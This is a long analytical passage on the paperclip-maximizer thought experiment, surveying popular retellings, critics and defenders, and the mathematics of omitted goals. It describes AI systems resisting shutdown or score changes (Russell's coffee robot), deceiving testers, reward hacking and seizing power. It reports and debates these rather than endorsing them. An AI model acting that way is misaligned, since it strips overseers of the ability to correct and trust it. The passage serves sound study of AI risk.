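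Other accounts differ on whether anyone asked for paperclips. The Week's *AI* describes an AI "instructed" to make as many as possible, then offers a "more plausible" case in which an AI told to solve climate change decides to wipe out humanity. The second goal is more sensible, but in both cases a machine carries out a person's order too literally. In *Techies do not believe that artificial intelligence will run out of control*, a press piece reposted by Innovation Toronto, the AI "decides" to amass paperclips, an idea the piece also credits to Bostrom. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a talk criticizing Bostrom's book, summarizes the fear as a machine with "its own hypergoals." These last two are closer to the learned-goal version, in that nobody asks for the bad outcome. But a reader could easily take "decides" to mean that the machine weighed its options and chose paperclips,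 which is not part of that worry.

### Are scholars more careful?

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that international law obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They use the paperclip maximizer to illustrate "catastrophic consequences from misinterpretation," but the AI they describe doesn't misinterpret anything. Somebody tells it to make paperclips, and it uses up humanity because it places no priority on human life. They also compare such systems with Amelia Bedelia, a housekeeper in a children's book who sprinkles dust on the furniture when told to dust it. Amelia is a good example of the literal-instruction version, but unlike this AI, she fails because she doesn't know what her employers mean.

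Druzin and colleagues are careful about other things. They call the paperclips and a similar example about smiling babies "cartoon stories designed to make their point through exaggeration," and they accurately explain why an AI with a harmless goal might resist being switched off. Their legal argument rests on the precautionary principle, under which states should act against a possible grave harm before the science is certain, so it doesn't depend on paperclips. Their confusion about misinterpretation therefore makes their account of the danger less clear but does little to weaken their conclusion.

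Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, is skeptical that AI will cause human extinction. In his version of the story, "we program" a superintelligent AI to optimize paperclip production. He treats this as a fable in the tradition of King Midas and tales about genies, and distinguishes it from reward hacking, which he calls a real problem and compares to schools teaching to the test. Few newspaper versions make this distinction. His retelling of Yudkowsky's smiley-face example is less exact. In it, the AI notices that happy people smile and adopts smiles as its own measure of success, whereas in Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter the programmers chose the pictures of smiling people.

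| Retelling | Who sets the goal | What goes wrong | Forecast or illustration | Who gets the credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban | Engineers | The programmed goal gives no weight to human life | An invented story, offered as the kind of thing experts fear | Bostrom, Hawking, Musk and Gates |
| *Universal Paperclips* | The game itself | Nothing, from the player's point of view | Fiction | Bostrom, according to reviewers |
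| The drone story | Military trainers | Points for destroying targets, at first with no penalty for killing the operator | A test result, then a hypothetical | An unnamed source outside the military |
| Associated Press, in ABC News | The opening doesn't say | Paper clip factories cover the Earth | A thought experiment in a list of possible disasters | AI researchers in general |
| Walsh, as Live Science introduces him | Whoever writes the prompt | A careless prompt | A risk, explained through a legend | The King Midas legend |
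| Druzin and colleagues | Whoever assigns the task | "Misinterpretation," though the AI described simply gives human life no priority | An exaggerated illustration | Bostrom |
| Heylighen | "We" | The goal leaves out everything else people value | A fable | Bostrom |

The two papers are better than most of the popular accounts at marking the story as an illustration, but no better at explaining where a bad goal might come from. In none of the seven retellings does the machine acquire its goal by accident in training. Somebody also gives the AI its goal in Bostrom's own factory example in *Superintelligence*, so by that standard most of these writers got the setup about right. Anyone who thinks accidental goals were always the point of the example will still see a widespread error. The writers' clearer mistakes were presenting an imagined test as a real one and suggesting that the machine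 fails to understand people.

### What the stories do to audiences

Seven hand-picked retellings can show that distortion occurs, but not how common it is. To find that out, researchers would need to take a large sample of all the articles that mention the example and have several people independently answer the same questions about each. They would also need to decide in advance what counts as the correct version, which is much of what the dispute is about.

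Better evidence exists on how the public reacts to news about extinction from AI. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the common complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in all. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about harms it already causes, such as bias, or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but not less concerned about present harms, which worried participants more in any case.

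This is good evidence against the idea that frightening headlines crowd out other worries, at least in the short term. It is much weaker evidence about the paperclip story, because the headlines dealt with catastrophe in general and didn't explain how it would happen. No well-known study isolates the effect of the paperclip story. To test it, researchers could give one group the factory version, another an example like the replacement kettles, and a third no story at all, then ask everyone what they think causes the danger and how seriously they take it. Until somebody does this, claims that the example has won people over or put them off rest mostly on anecdote.

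### The example as a teaching device

Teachers use thought experiments about AI partly because the systems don't exist yet. The Associated Press quotes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic over what he saw as irresponsible AI development, admitting that "it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios." The paperclip example is specific and takes a minute to tell. It also helps with a question many newcomers ask, which is why people would build a machine that wanted to do something bad. Urban says he couldn't see why either, and used to find evil robots in films unrealistic. The paperclip example answers this question well because its machine kills people while pursuing a harmless goal.

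McDonald argues in *Alternative Thought Experiments for AI Safety* that many listeners assume anything as intelligent as the paperclip maximizer must also know right from wrong. They may therefore hear a story about a machine turning evil, and blame the machine when they should be thinking about the people who set its goal. McDonald suggests starting with the rooks at Puy du Fou, a French theme park, where staff trained six rooks to pick up litter and drop it in a box that gave them a treat. The scheme mostly worked, but some birds dropped in bits of wood to get the treat.

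The birds illustrate the flawed-measure version without the distractions of superintelligence, because nobody thinks they are evil or expects them to care about keeping the park tidy. They don't show why greater capability would make the problem worse, since a rook can do no more harm than putting wood in a box. McDonald therefore introduces the orthogonality thesis separately and keeps the paperclip maximizer for the catastrophic case. This order seems sensible, but it is his opinion, and he doesn't report testing it with an audience.

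The example's absurdity may also put people off. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a cybersecurity researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council on risk, told the Associated Press that doomsday arguments are "sci-fi" and appeal to "a certain childish style of thinking." He was speaking of such arguments in general, but the paperclip example is unlikely to persuade him. Erik J. Larson's essay *Will AI really turn us into paperclips?* (Engelsberg Ideas, 2026) appears under a summary that says such thought experiments reveal less about AI than about "our own intuitions and fears."

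That is fair as a warning against treating the story as evidence that such a machine will exist. But whoever set the goal, the example is still good for correcting students who assume that a superintelligence would have to be benevolent. The factory version is more likely to mislead them about how a real system might end up with a bad goal, because it starts with somebody asking for paperclips.

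## The objection that no intelligent machine would be so stupid

For many critics, the absurdity of the example is more than a problem of presentation. They think it describes a machine that could not exist, because anything clever enough to conquer the world would know that nobody wanted it to. Their objection has three steps:

1. To take over the world, an AI would need to understand people extremely well.
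2. An AI that understood people that well would know that whoever set its goal did not want everyone to die for the sake of paperclips.
3. An AI that knew this would not kill everyone to make paperclips.

If all three steps are true, an AI will be either too stupid to take over the world or too sensible to do it for paperclips. Bostrom and most others who worry about such machines roughly accept the first two steps, so the dispute is mainly about the third. Some critics make a separate claim that the people who built the machine would have to be stupid too.

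### Stupid machines and stupid makers

The psychologist Steven Pinker makes both claims in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, an extract from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. He calls several scenarios "self-refuting," including the paperclips, an AI that floods a town while keeping the water behind a dam at the right level, and Yudkowsky's galaxy of tiny smiley faces. He argues that they require people brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to put it in charge of the universe without testing it, and an AI brilliant enough to rewire brains that still causes havoc through "elementary blunders of misunderstanding." Pinker thinks working out what a speaker means is part of intelligence. He writes that only a robot in a television comedy would respond to "Kill the light" by shooting the light with a pistol.

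This answers the literal-instruction version well. If Mary is as clever as the story requires, John can ask her for paperclips and rely on her to know that he wants a few boxes. But Pinker wrongly treats the smiley faces as another misunderstanding. In Yudkowsky's example, the AI learns a category that fits its training pictures and acts on it, without misunderstanding anything anyone said.

Pinker's opponents can also use his own argument to reject the third step. Earlier in the same piece, he argues that a clever AI would have no reason to want power, because "the goals are extraneous to the intelligence" and being smart is different from wanting something. If so, an AI could be smart enough to know what people want without wanting it too. Pinker might answer that a machine pursuing only one goal isn't intelligent. He calls such a machine "artificially stupid" in an interview excerpted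 in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?* But that is an objection to single goals, which not every version of the worry assumes.

In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, instead criticize the expectation that intelligent machines will seek power. They think people expect this because intelligence and dominance went together in our primate ancestors. They argue that AI did not go through natural selection, so it has no need of a survival instinct, and "intelligence can serve whatever goals we set for it." That last remark is close to the orthogonality thesis. Zador and LeCun never mention paperclips, and their article doesn't really attack any of the three versions, because none requires an instinct to dominate.

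Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, pressed LeCun on this in an online exchange, which a reader preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Russell's example was a robot that is rewarded only for fetching coffee. Suppose the reward is 1, and there is a small probability *ε* that a person nearby will switch the robot off before it finishes. If the robot ignores the person, its expected reward is 1 − *ε*. If it can first press a button that disables the person, without reducing its own reward, its expected reward is 1. Pressing the button is therefore better however small *ε* is, and the robot needs no hatred or survival instinct to press it.

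LeCun replied that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. In Russell's example, a safeguard could be a penalty *c* for disabling anyone. Pressing the button would then earn 1 − *c* instead of 1 − *ε*, which is an improvement only if the penalty is smaller than the risk of being switched off. Zador added that attacking people would rarely be a robot's best plan in practice, because they would retaliate. Russell objected that Zador had changed the problem. Russell was right about the mathematics, but a toy example can't show how often real designers will forget the penalty or set it too low.

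LeCun's charge of stupidity is strongest against the literal-instruction version, in which somebody gives a machine what he calls "moronic objectives with no safeguards." It is weaker against the flawed-measure version, as his own example showed. As an example of companies correcting their objectives, he said Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier and dropped time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell said this proved his point. Facebook's engineers were hardly stupid, but they had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people.

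LeCun's better answer is that Facebook fixed the mistake. That is reassuring as long as people can still change the system, and Facebook's algorithm had no way to stop them. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of solving such problems, while Russell was unwilling to accept the remaining 0.1 percent risk to humanity's survival. In *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, the alignment researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, complained that nobody in the exchange had focused on the right question, which was how likely seeking power is to be an AI's best strategy, or one it would learn. The complaint is fair, because Russell had shown only that seeking power can be the best strategy, and LeCun had shown only that it need not be.

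Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, attacks the flawed-measure version more directly. *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014) considers an AI whose programmers want it to make people happy and which decides to put everyone on a drip. Loosemore thinks such an AI would have to follow a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility," meaning it could never consider that its reasoning had gone wrong once it reached a conclusion. But a superintelligence, in his view, would know that its reasoning was fallible, and its programmers' protests would be strong evidence of an error. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a fuller version published the next year, adds that an AI capable of ignoring such evidence about the drips would probably have ignored evidence throughout its development, and so would never have become superintelligent.

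The literal-minded machine Loosemore criticizes appears in a 2012 chapter he quotes, in which Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm, of Yudkowsky's institute, compare a superintelligent AI to a "Golem Genie" that "recognizes only precise specifications of rules and values." Critics who say that people in the field once taught something like the literal-instruction version can fairly cite this passage, even though the genie was an analogy.

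His argument works only if the drip plan is a mistake in the AI's reasoning. In a reply, *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a reader points out that an AI could doubt its beliefs without doubting its goal. Suppose the AI's code defines happiness as a certain brain chemistry. The AI might listen to a programmer who warns that the drip will not produce that chemistry. But like Bostrom's AI with the electrodes, it would not stop just because nobody had meant that by happiness.

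Loosemore suggests adding code that makes the AI check its plans with the programmers first. Yudkowsky had considered this and worried that the AI might rewire the programmers' brains so that they approved of everything. Loosemore reasonably asks why the AI would do that before getting permission. A working rule against acting without permission would forbid the rewiring too. So he shows that someone could design a safer machine, but not that a machine without the rule would add it to itself.

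Loosemore also argued that his opponents were imagining the wrong kind of machine, one that reasons in explicit logical statements and keeps its goals in a list. He expected intelligence to come from something more like a neural network, in which many weak influences jointly determine the answer. He was largely right about this, which makes examples that depend on one badly written line of code less convincing. His point is a much weaker answer to the learned-goal version, which is about systems whose goals nobody wrote down.

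Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, objects to the idea of intelligence behind the paperclip example. In 2021 she criticized the assumption that "pure rationality" could exist apart from emotion and culture. Her 2022 Quanta Magazine article, *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, describes the imagined superintelligence as a machine that surpasses people at every cognitive task but lacks common sense and waits for people to insert its goals. She finds nothing in psychology or neuroscience to support this. She argues that human intelligence is closely connected with our values, our sense of self and the society we live in, so she expects an AI's goals to develop through "its own social and cultural upbringing."

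Mitchell's point about common sense is another answer to the literal-instruction version. The rest of her argument challenges the orthogonality thesis, though human brains are limited evidence about all possible minds. Her positive view, however, is close to the starting point of the learned-goal version. If developers can't simply insert goals, and an AI picks them up as it develops, it might pick up goals that nobody chose. In one of her anecdotes, a Roomba vacuum cleaner earned a reward for speed and a penalty whenever its front bumper hit something, and it learned to drive backward. Mitchell presents this as a case of a computer misconstruing what people want, but the Roomba did well on the measure it was given, and more common sense wouldn't necessarily have changed its goal.

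### Knowing and caring

The standard reply to all these critics is that the AI would understand people but would not necessarily do what they want. Rob Bensinger summed this up in 2013 by saying that the genie knows but doesn't care. Con artists, for example, often understand their victims' wishes very well and use that understanding to take their money. Similarly, the customer-service system that learned to hand out replacement kettles might know that a caller wants a refund and use that knowledge to talk her out of it.

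The third step of the objection therefore fails as stated, because an AI that knows what people want will not necessarily act on it. Defenders of the objection can reply that if the AI will understand what people mean, people can simply tell it to do what they mean.

Bensinger answered that programmers would have to write the instruction before the AI could understand it. He imagined them writing the code of a fairly simple AI, which then improved itself until it was superintelligent. The instruction would have to be in the first version, so they couldn't ask the finished superintelligence to help them write it. If they got it slightly wrong, the later AI might see the mistake and have no reason to correct it.

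This argument was stronger in 2013 than it is now. Learning to imitate human text teaches a language model a great deal about what people mean before developers train it to follow instructions, so they already have some understanding to work with. But they still can't directly reward the model for caring what people mean, only for what it does, and a model that cares may behave the same way during training as one that only pretends to.

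The science fiction writer Ted Chiang argued in a 2017 BuzzFeed essay that Silicon Valley billionaires expect a superintelligence to stop at nothing because that is how they run their companies, and that they have created "a devil in their own image." The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) that a resemblance between two things is no evidence that one of them is imaginary. People call the Pentagon budget a black hole, for example, but that doesn't mean black holes don't exist. He added that the worry came from Bostrom in Oxford and from Yudkowsky, and that technology tycoons took it up later. Some of Alexander's readers objected that Chiang's real subject was capitalism. Chiang's comparison still helps the standard reply more than it hurts it, because, as Alexander notes, Facebook employs plenty of people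 who know that offline friendships are good for its users, but the company has little incentive to act on what they know.

However, the standard reply shows only that an AI could understand people without caring about them, not that training is likely to produce such an AI. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls it a "switcheroo" when people defend the modest claim that an intelligent AI could have bad goals, then proceed as if they had shown that it probably will.

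Bensinger gives one reason to expect a system to understand people without caring about them. Understanding the world helps with nearly any goal, while caring about people helps with very few. Training a system on almost any difficult task that involves people should therefore improve its understanding of them, but will make it care more about them only where caring raises its score. This argument is plausible but incomplete, because developers also train their systems to be considerate and helpful, and nobody can determine by reasoning alone how well that works.

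In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc replies to philosophers who challenge four reasons for thinking that humanity would survive extremely powerful AI. Svarc finds the evidence on this point thin. The philosophers cite examples of goal misgeneralization collected by Shah and colleagues, such as a language model that asks a needless question before adding 6 and 2. Shah and colleagues deliberately designed many of these examples to display the problem, and they said that the examples reveal little about how often it happens in practice. Asking a needless question is also very different from wanting to destroy humanity.

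Svarc also has an objection that applies even if an AI ends up with goals that conflict with ours. A father needs some money and influence to look after his children, but that doesn't mean he should always want more, however much it harms everyone else. An AI might likewise seek some power without seeking all of it, particularly if it also cared about avoiding violence or deferring to people. Joe Carlsmith makes a related point in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*. He argues that building an AI that follows instructions safely depends most on the AI rejecting options such as escaping or seizing control. If it reliably does, its other motives can be somewhat strange without causing a disaster.

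These are good reasons to doubt that a small flaw in an AI's values must be fatal. But they don't show that developers can make an AI reliably refuse to seize power, especially in situations that training did not cover.

### Two senses of intelligence

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, make a more careful objection that doesn't depend on the AI misunderstanding anyone. They say the usual argument that superintelligent AI might wipe out humanity rests on two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal.

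Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first it means general intelligence, the full range of human mental abilities at a much higher level. In the second it means instrumental intelligence, skill at finding ways to reach a given goal. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

They then try to repair the argument by using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, the AI should be able to do what people do, including asking whether its goals are any good. A person brought up to count grains of sand could think it over and stop.

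If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, it is hard to see why the AI would be dangerous. The program AlphaGo plays Go better than any human, but it has no information about the world beyond the board. To become a threat, it would have to take a wider view and realize, for instance, that it can't win if somebody turns it off. Müller and Cannon ask why an AI that can widen its view that far would stop before asking whether winning is worth it. They imagine a vastly improved AlphaGo that can work out that killing everyone would improve its chances of winning, but can't conclude that "some things are more important than me winning at Go."

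Müller and Cannon want to know why the genie would go on not caring once it had thought about the matter, so repeating that it knows but doesn't care won't answer them. The mathematician Häggström (2021) tries to explain why in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. He agrees that a superintelligence could think about its goals and sometimes would. But it needs a standard to decide whether one goal is better than another, and the only standard a paperclip maximizer has is the number of paperclips. If it wonders whether to protect ecosystems instead, it will ask which goal would lead to more paperclips, and the answer will nearly always be the goal it already has. All of this is instrumental reasoning, so Häggström concludes that the argument needs only one kind of intelligence.

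He treats the improved AlphaGo the same way. It can consider the thought that killing everyone is bad, other things being equal. But if "bad" means "leads to fewer wins," the thought is false, and greater intelligence should make a machine less likely to believe false things. The AI could also fully understand that killing everyone is bad by human standards, but this would not give it a reason to stop.

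Häggström allows that a paperclip maximizer might change its goal in unusual circumstances. For instance, a stronger AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip it found unless the maximizer agreed to care about ecosystems, and promise to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if the maximizer agreed. The maximizer would then give up its goal because doing so would result in more paperclips.

Häggström also says that his reply would fail if there were objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and discovering them would compel it to act on them. A superintelligence would then probably give up on paperclips. He calls this combination of claims the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts that it is true, since philosophers dispute all three. Even if it were true, people might not be safe. Müller and Cannon themselves accept that a superintelligence might conclude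 that human extinction was for the best.

The weak point in Häggström's reply is its assumption that the AI has one fixed goal by which it judges everything else. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why the machine couldn't see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have had paperclips as its final goal. He admits that this answer is partly circular, because it assumes that an AI can have a stable final goal, which is part of what he is defending.

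People often change their goals without consulting any fixed standard, and a trained neural network might do the same. Häggström mentions an intermediate possibility, suggested by the researcher Stuart Armstrong, in which an AI's goals shift as it reflects and eventually settle into one of a limited number of sets. Developers would then have to make sure the AI's initial goals were close to a good set.

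So Häggström successfully defends the argument against the charge that it uses a word in two senses, at least for a machine with a fixed final goal. Whether people will build such machines is a separate question. But Müller and Cannon's alternative is not very comforting either, since an AI that can reconsider its goals might abandon good ones as well as bad ones. Müller and Cannon accept that a powerful AI with only instrumental intelligence could do great damage, and they think the risk of extinction is still worth investigating.

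### Would it fail the small jobs first?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that organizations give a technology important work only after it has done well at less important work. Their objection doesn't depend on what intelligence is. Any system that took commands too literally, they write, "would fail these earlier tests." They give the example of a robot sent to a store to get paperclips as quickly as possible. If it broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anybody let it run a factory.

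Pinker had also said that engineers test their machines before using them, but Narayanan and Kapoor better explain why testing matters. Their objection is close to decisive against the literal-instruction version, because if Mary is willing to drain John's bank account for paperclips, she will probably cause trouble the first time he asks her for envelopes.

It is less effective against the flawed-measure version, because tests catch only what the testers think to check. An algorithm that maximizes clicks will do well in a trial that counts clicks, and its designers may not discover the flaw until it has millions of users. The kettle system, an example of the learned-goal version, would also pass every test until the kettles began to overheat.

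A more capable system might behave well in tests because it knows they are tests. Yudkowsky's smiley-face AI does something similar while it is weak. But a machine that knows what its testers want, and gives it to them until they trust it, has plenty of common sense. People who reply to Narayanan and Kapoor in this way have therefore given up the literal-instruction version. They also need evidence that training could produce a machine that deceives its testers.

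Narayanan and Kapoor call such deception "a mere engineering problem," though an important one. Developers already test for it, and they can examine a system's internals as well as its behavior. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that this advantage depends on how the system works and how much developers invest in understanding it. They are right that deception isn't magic, but some engineering problems take decades to solve, and developers may give such systems serious power before they solve this one.

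The objection also assumes that organizations will take their time. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. Companies in a hurry may move a system from small jobs to large ones before they have learned much about it.

Even after patient testing, a system's good record on work that people can easily check may be weak evidence of how it will handle work that they can't.

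## Whether the argument needs a single simple goal

Pinker complained that a machine with only one goal would be "artificially stupid." Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has since made a similar but better-informed objection, though he thinks AI could be catastrophic. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, his January 2026 essay on the dangers of powerful AI, he criticizes people who believe that training will inevitably produce AI that seeks power. He says they rely on a hidden assumption that AI models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal" and pursue it "in a clean, consequentialist manner."

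According to Amodei, Anthropic's researchers have found that a language model picks up a vast range of humanlike motivations, or "personas," from the text it learns to predict. He thinks later training mostly selects among these personas rather than giving the model a new goal. Training can also teach a model how to carry out a task, so it doesn't have to work out every step from the goal alone. He still considers misalignment a real danger, for reasons that don't depend on a model having a single goal.

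### Did anyone assume one goal?

Yudkowsky's organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called Amodei's description a common misconception. Zvi Mowshowitz called it a straw man in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a reply in his AI newsletter. Both relied on a passage by Yudkowsky that was circulating in March 2025, ten months before Amodei's essay. In it, Yudkowsky says he talked about a superintelligence that wanted one thing because the mechanics are easier to explain that way. He argues that a superintelligence that wanted paperclips and staples, or a hundred different things, would produce the same results. "The number of things It wants bears zero relevance to anything," he writes. He adds that people care about many things but never arrange specks of dust into heaps with a prime number of specks, so they too would look monomaniacal to an agent that cared only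 about such heaps.

The texts mostly support Yudkowsky's account of what the field assumed. Arbital applies the term "paperclip maximizer" to any AI whose goal isn't very close to what humans prefer, even if the goal is less stupid than making paperclips. Carlsmith quotes Nate Soares of MIRI, who expects the first artificial minds to be a "terrible spaghetti-code mess" with no separate goal that the rest of the mind serves. Carlsmith's own 2021 restatement of the argument doesn't need a single goal either. Amodei may have had other people in mind, but he doesn't say who, and Mowshowitz quotes Harlan Stewart criticizing him for not naming them.

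A commenter who shares MIRI's fears defended Amodei in the online discussion of his essay. The commenter imagined a superintelligence that wants both paperclips and staples, but whose desire for more paperclips levels off sooner. It would eventually turn nearly everything into staples, so its behavior would look single-minded even though it has two goals. The commenter thought Amodei's main mistake was calling this single-mindedness a hidden assumption, when people had carefully argued for it as a conclusion.

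Mowshowitz comes close to conceding the point when he writes that for a sufficiently advanced AI, a set of complex goals "collapses to the same thing" as one narrow goal. Soares also expects a messy mind to resolve its internal conflicts as it reflects on them. So Amodei was wrong about the argument's starting point but roughly right about the kind of machine it predicts. Whether the prediction follows depends on how an agent with several goals divides its resources.

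### Paperclips and staples

Suppose an AI has *R* units of resources and can turn each unit into one paperclip or one staple. It makes *x* paperclips and *y* staples, so *x* + *y* = *R*. The split depends on its utility function, the formula that scores each outcome.

In the simplest case, every extra item adds the same amount to the score. Arbital defines the paperclip maximizer this way, with utility rising linearly with the number of paperclips and how long they last. If each paperclip adds 2 and each staple adds 3, the AI makes only staples, however large *R* is, just as it would if it didn't value paperclips at all.

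Yudkowsky had in mind goals that level off. One example is *U* = (1 − e^(−*x*)) + (1 − 1/(1 + *y*)), where *x* is the number of paperclips and *y* the number of staples. Both terms rise from 0 toward 1, but the paperclip term rises much faster. The AI does best when spending a little more on paperclips would add as much to *U* as spending a little more on staples. *U* increases at a rate of e^(−*x*) for paperclips and 1/(1 + *y*)² for staples, and setting these equal gives *x* = 2 ln(1 + *y*). With 10 units of resources, the AI makes about 3.9 paperclips and 6.1 staples. With a million units, it makes about 28 paperclips and spends the rest on staples, as the commenter would predict.

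Other formulas give different results. If *U* = ln *x* + ln *y*, doubling the number of either item always adds the same amount, so the AI splits its resources evenly whether it has ten units or a million. If the logarithms have weights of 0.99 for paperclips and 0.01 for staples, the AI spends 1 percent of its resources on staples at every *R*. The AI can also keep making both items when their terms level off at different rates. With *U* = (1 − e^(−2*x*)) + (1 − e^(−*y*)), the paperclip term levels off twice as fast, but the AI still spends about a third of its resources on paperclips.

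| Utility function | Smaller share when *R* = 10 | When *R* = 1,000 | When *R* = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2*x* + 3*y* | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| (1 − e^(−*x*)) + (1 − 1/(1 + *y*)) | 39% | 1.4% | 0.003% |
| (1 − e^(−2*x*)) + (1 − e^(−*y*)) | 36% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.99 ln *x* + 0.01 ln *y* | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| ln *x* + ln *y* | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Yudkowsky's claim that the number of goals is irrelevant is too strong, because a second goal changes almost nothing under some formulas, while under others the AI would devote half the universe to it. The commenter's prediction also holds only for a particular kind of formula, and nobody has shown that a trained AI would have one.

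A tiny share can still be enough. In the case where paperclips get only 0.003 percent, those 28 paperclips bring their term to within about a trillionth of its maximum, and the AI stops there because more would add almost nothing. If that term stood for people living in comfort, a tiny fraction of a very large total might be plenty for them, provided the AI's idea of comfort was close to theirs.

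Things that don't appear in the formula do much worse. Suppose people want some of the resources for parks, but the AI's formula has no term for parks. With every formula in the table, the AI makes no parks at any *R*, because it could raise its score by spending those resources on something else. Yudkowsky considers this part of the argument essential. His concern is that the AI's list doesn't include a universe full of happy beings who care about one another. He thinks a list of a hundred goals has practically no more chance of including that than a list of one, just as a hundred monkeys have practically no more chance than one of typing Shakespeare.

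The comparison with monkeys assumes that each goal has a minuscule chance of being a good one. If that chance is one in a billion, a list of a hundred goals has only about a one in ten million chance of including a good one. But if each goal has an independent 2 percent chance of leading the AI to look after people, a list of a hundred will include at least one such goal about 87 percent of the time. Goals that a model learns from the same human text won't be independent, so the true figure could be quite different. Still, if Amodei is right that models inherit humanlike motivations, the chance for each goal may be far from minuscule. Yudkowsky replies that learning from human writing could make a good outcome vastly more likely and still leave it very unlikely. That is possible, but the comparison with monkeys isn't evidence for it.

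### What happens to whatever the goal leaves out

Stuart Russell described the problem of missing goods in general terms in 2014, in a passage that Neth quotes in *Against Proxy Optimization*. When a system optimizes a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, Russell says, it will "often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values." If people care about one of those variables, they may hate the result.

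For example, the company with the customer-service system might score it on how many complaints it closes and how little it spends on each, but not on whether it protects callers' privacy. If reading more of a caller's private messages always helps a little to close the complaint, the system will read all of them. It will leave the color of the office walls alone, because changing the color wouldn't improve its score. Russell's "often" allows for such cases. He illustrates the point with King Midas and the genie, which makes it sound like the literal-instruction version, but the mathematics applies equally to a sensible score that leaves something out.

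In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) turned this intuition into a theorem. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world and always want more of each. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute eventually means lowering another, and each attribute has a minimum value. A person gives a robot a fixed scoring rule that depends on only some of the attributes, and the robot maximizes its score.

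Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of these four quantities, whose squares can't add up to more than 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement quality in the algorithm's score, since well-being is extremely hard to measure.

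Suppose the site starts with 3 points each for revenue and engagement and 6 each for diversity and well-being, a total of 18. The algorithm's score counts only revenue and engagement, so it shifts resources toward them. The site might then reach 5 points for each attribute, for a total of 20, the best possible. But the algorithm's score is still rising, so it keeps shifting resources. If no attribute can fall below zero, the site ends with about 7.1 points each for revenue and engagement and none for diversity or well-being. The total is now about 14.1, lower than at the start.

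Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the world eventually settles into some state, every attribute missing from the score will be at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to get a higher score. This doesn't yet mean people end up worse off, because life at the floor might be tolerable.

Their main theorem adds two conditions. The first, compactness, means roughly that a large enough change to the world in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. The second is that at least one neglected attribute can fall low enough. Under these conditions, optimizing the score will eventually push people below any given level of well-being. This happens whatever method the robot uses, and even if the designers include 999 of the thousand things people care about. The result is the most rigorous support available for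 Yudkowsky's view that a longer list doesn't make an AI safe.

Neth thinks these are the wrong conditions. In one of his examples, people value happiness plus beauty, but an optimizer maximizes happiness alone. A world that starts with 3 of each ends with about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty, so its total value falls from 6 to about 4.25. A world that starts with 2 of each ends in the same place, but its total rises slightly from 4. Compactness holds in both cases, so it can't by itself explain when optimization does harm. Compactness also fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get, although optimizing a flawed score can still do harm in such a world.

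Neth proposes a simpler condition. Suppose some attribute missing from the score is now above its minimum, and every possible world with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. Then maximizing the score must eventually make things worse than doing nothing. The condition is plausible for something like human freedom, if the score omits it and the optimizer can raise the score by taking it away. Neth points out that such results apply only in the long run. They don't establish how soon the harm begins or whether people would notice in time to stop it.

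The theorem also assumes that nobody changes the score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can keep gaining from an imperfect robot if they regularly update its score to include whatever they currently care about most, provided the robot doesn't waste resources or change the world faster than people can react. Facebook did something similar when it stopped maximizing clicks. The result gives some mathematical support to LeCun's argument that designers correct their mistakes. But the method works only if the robot lets people change its score, and instrumental convergence is a reason to expect that a sufficiently capable one wouldn't.

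### Is value fragile?

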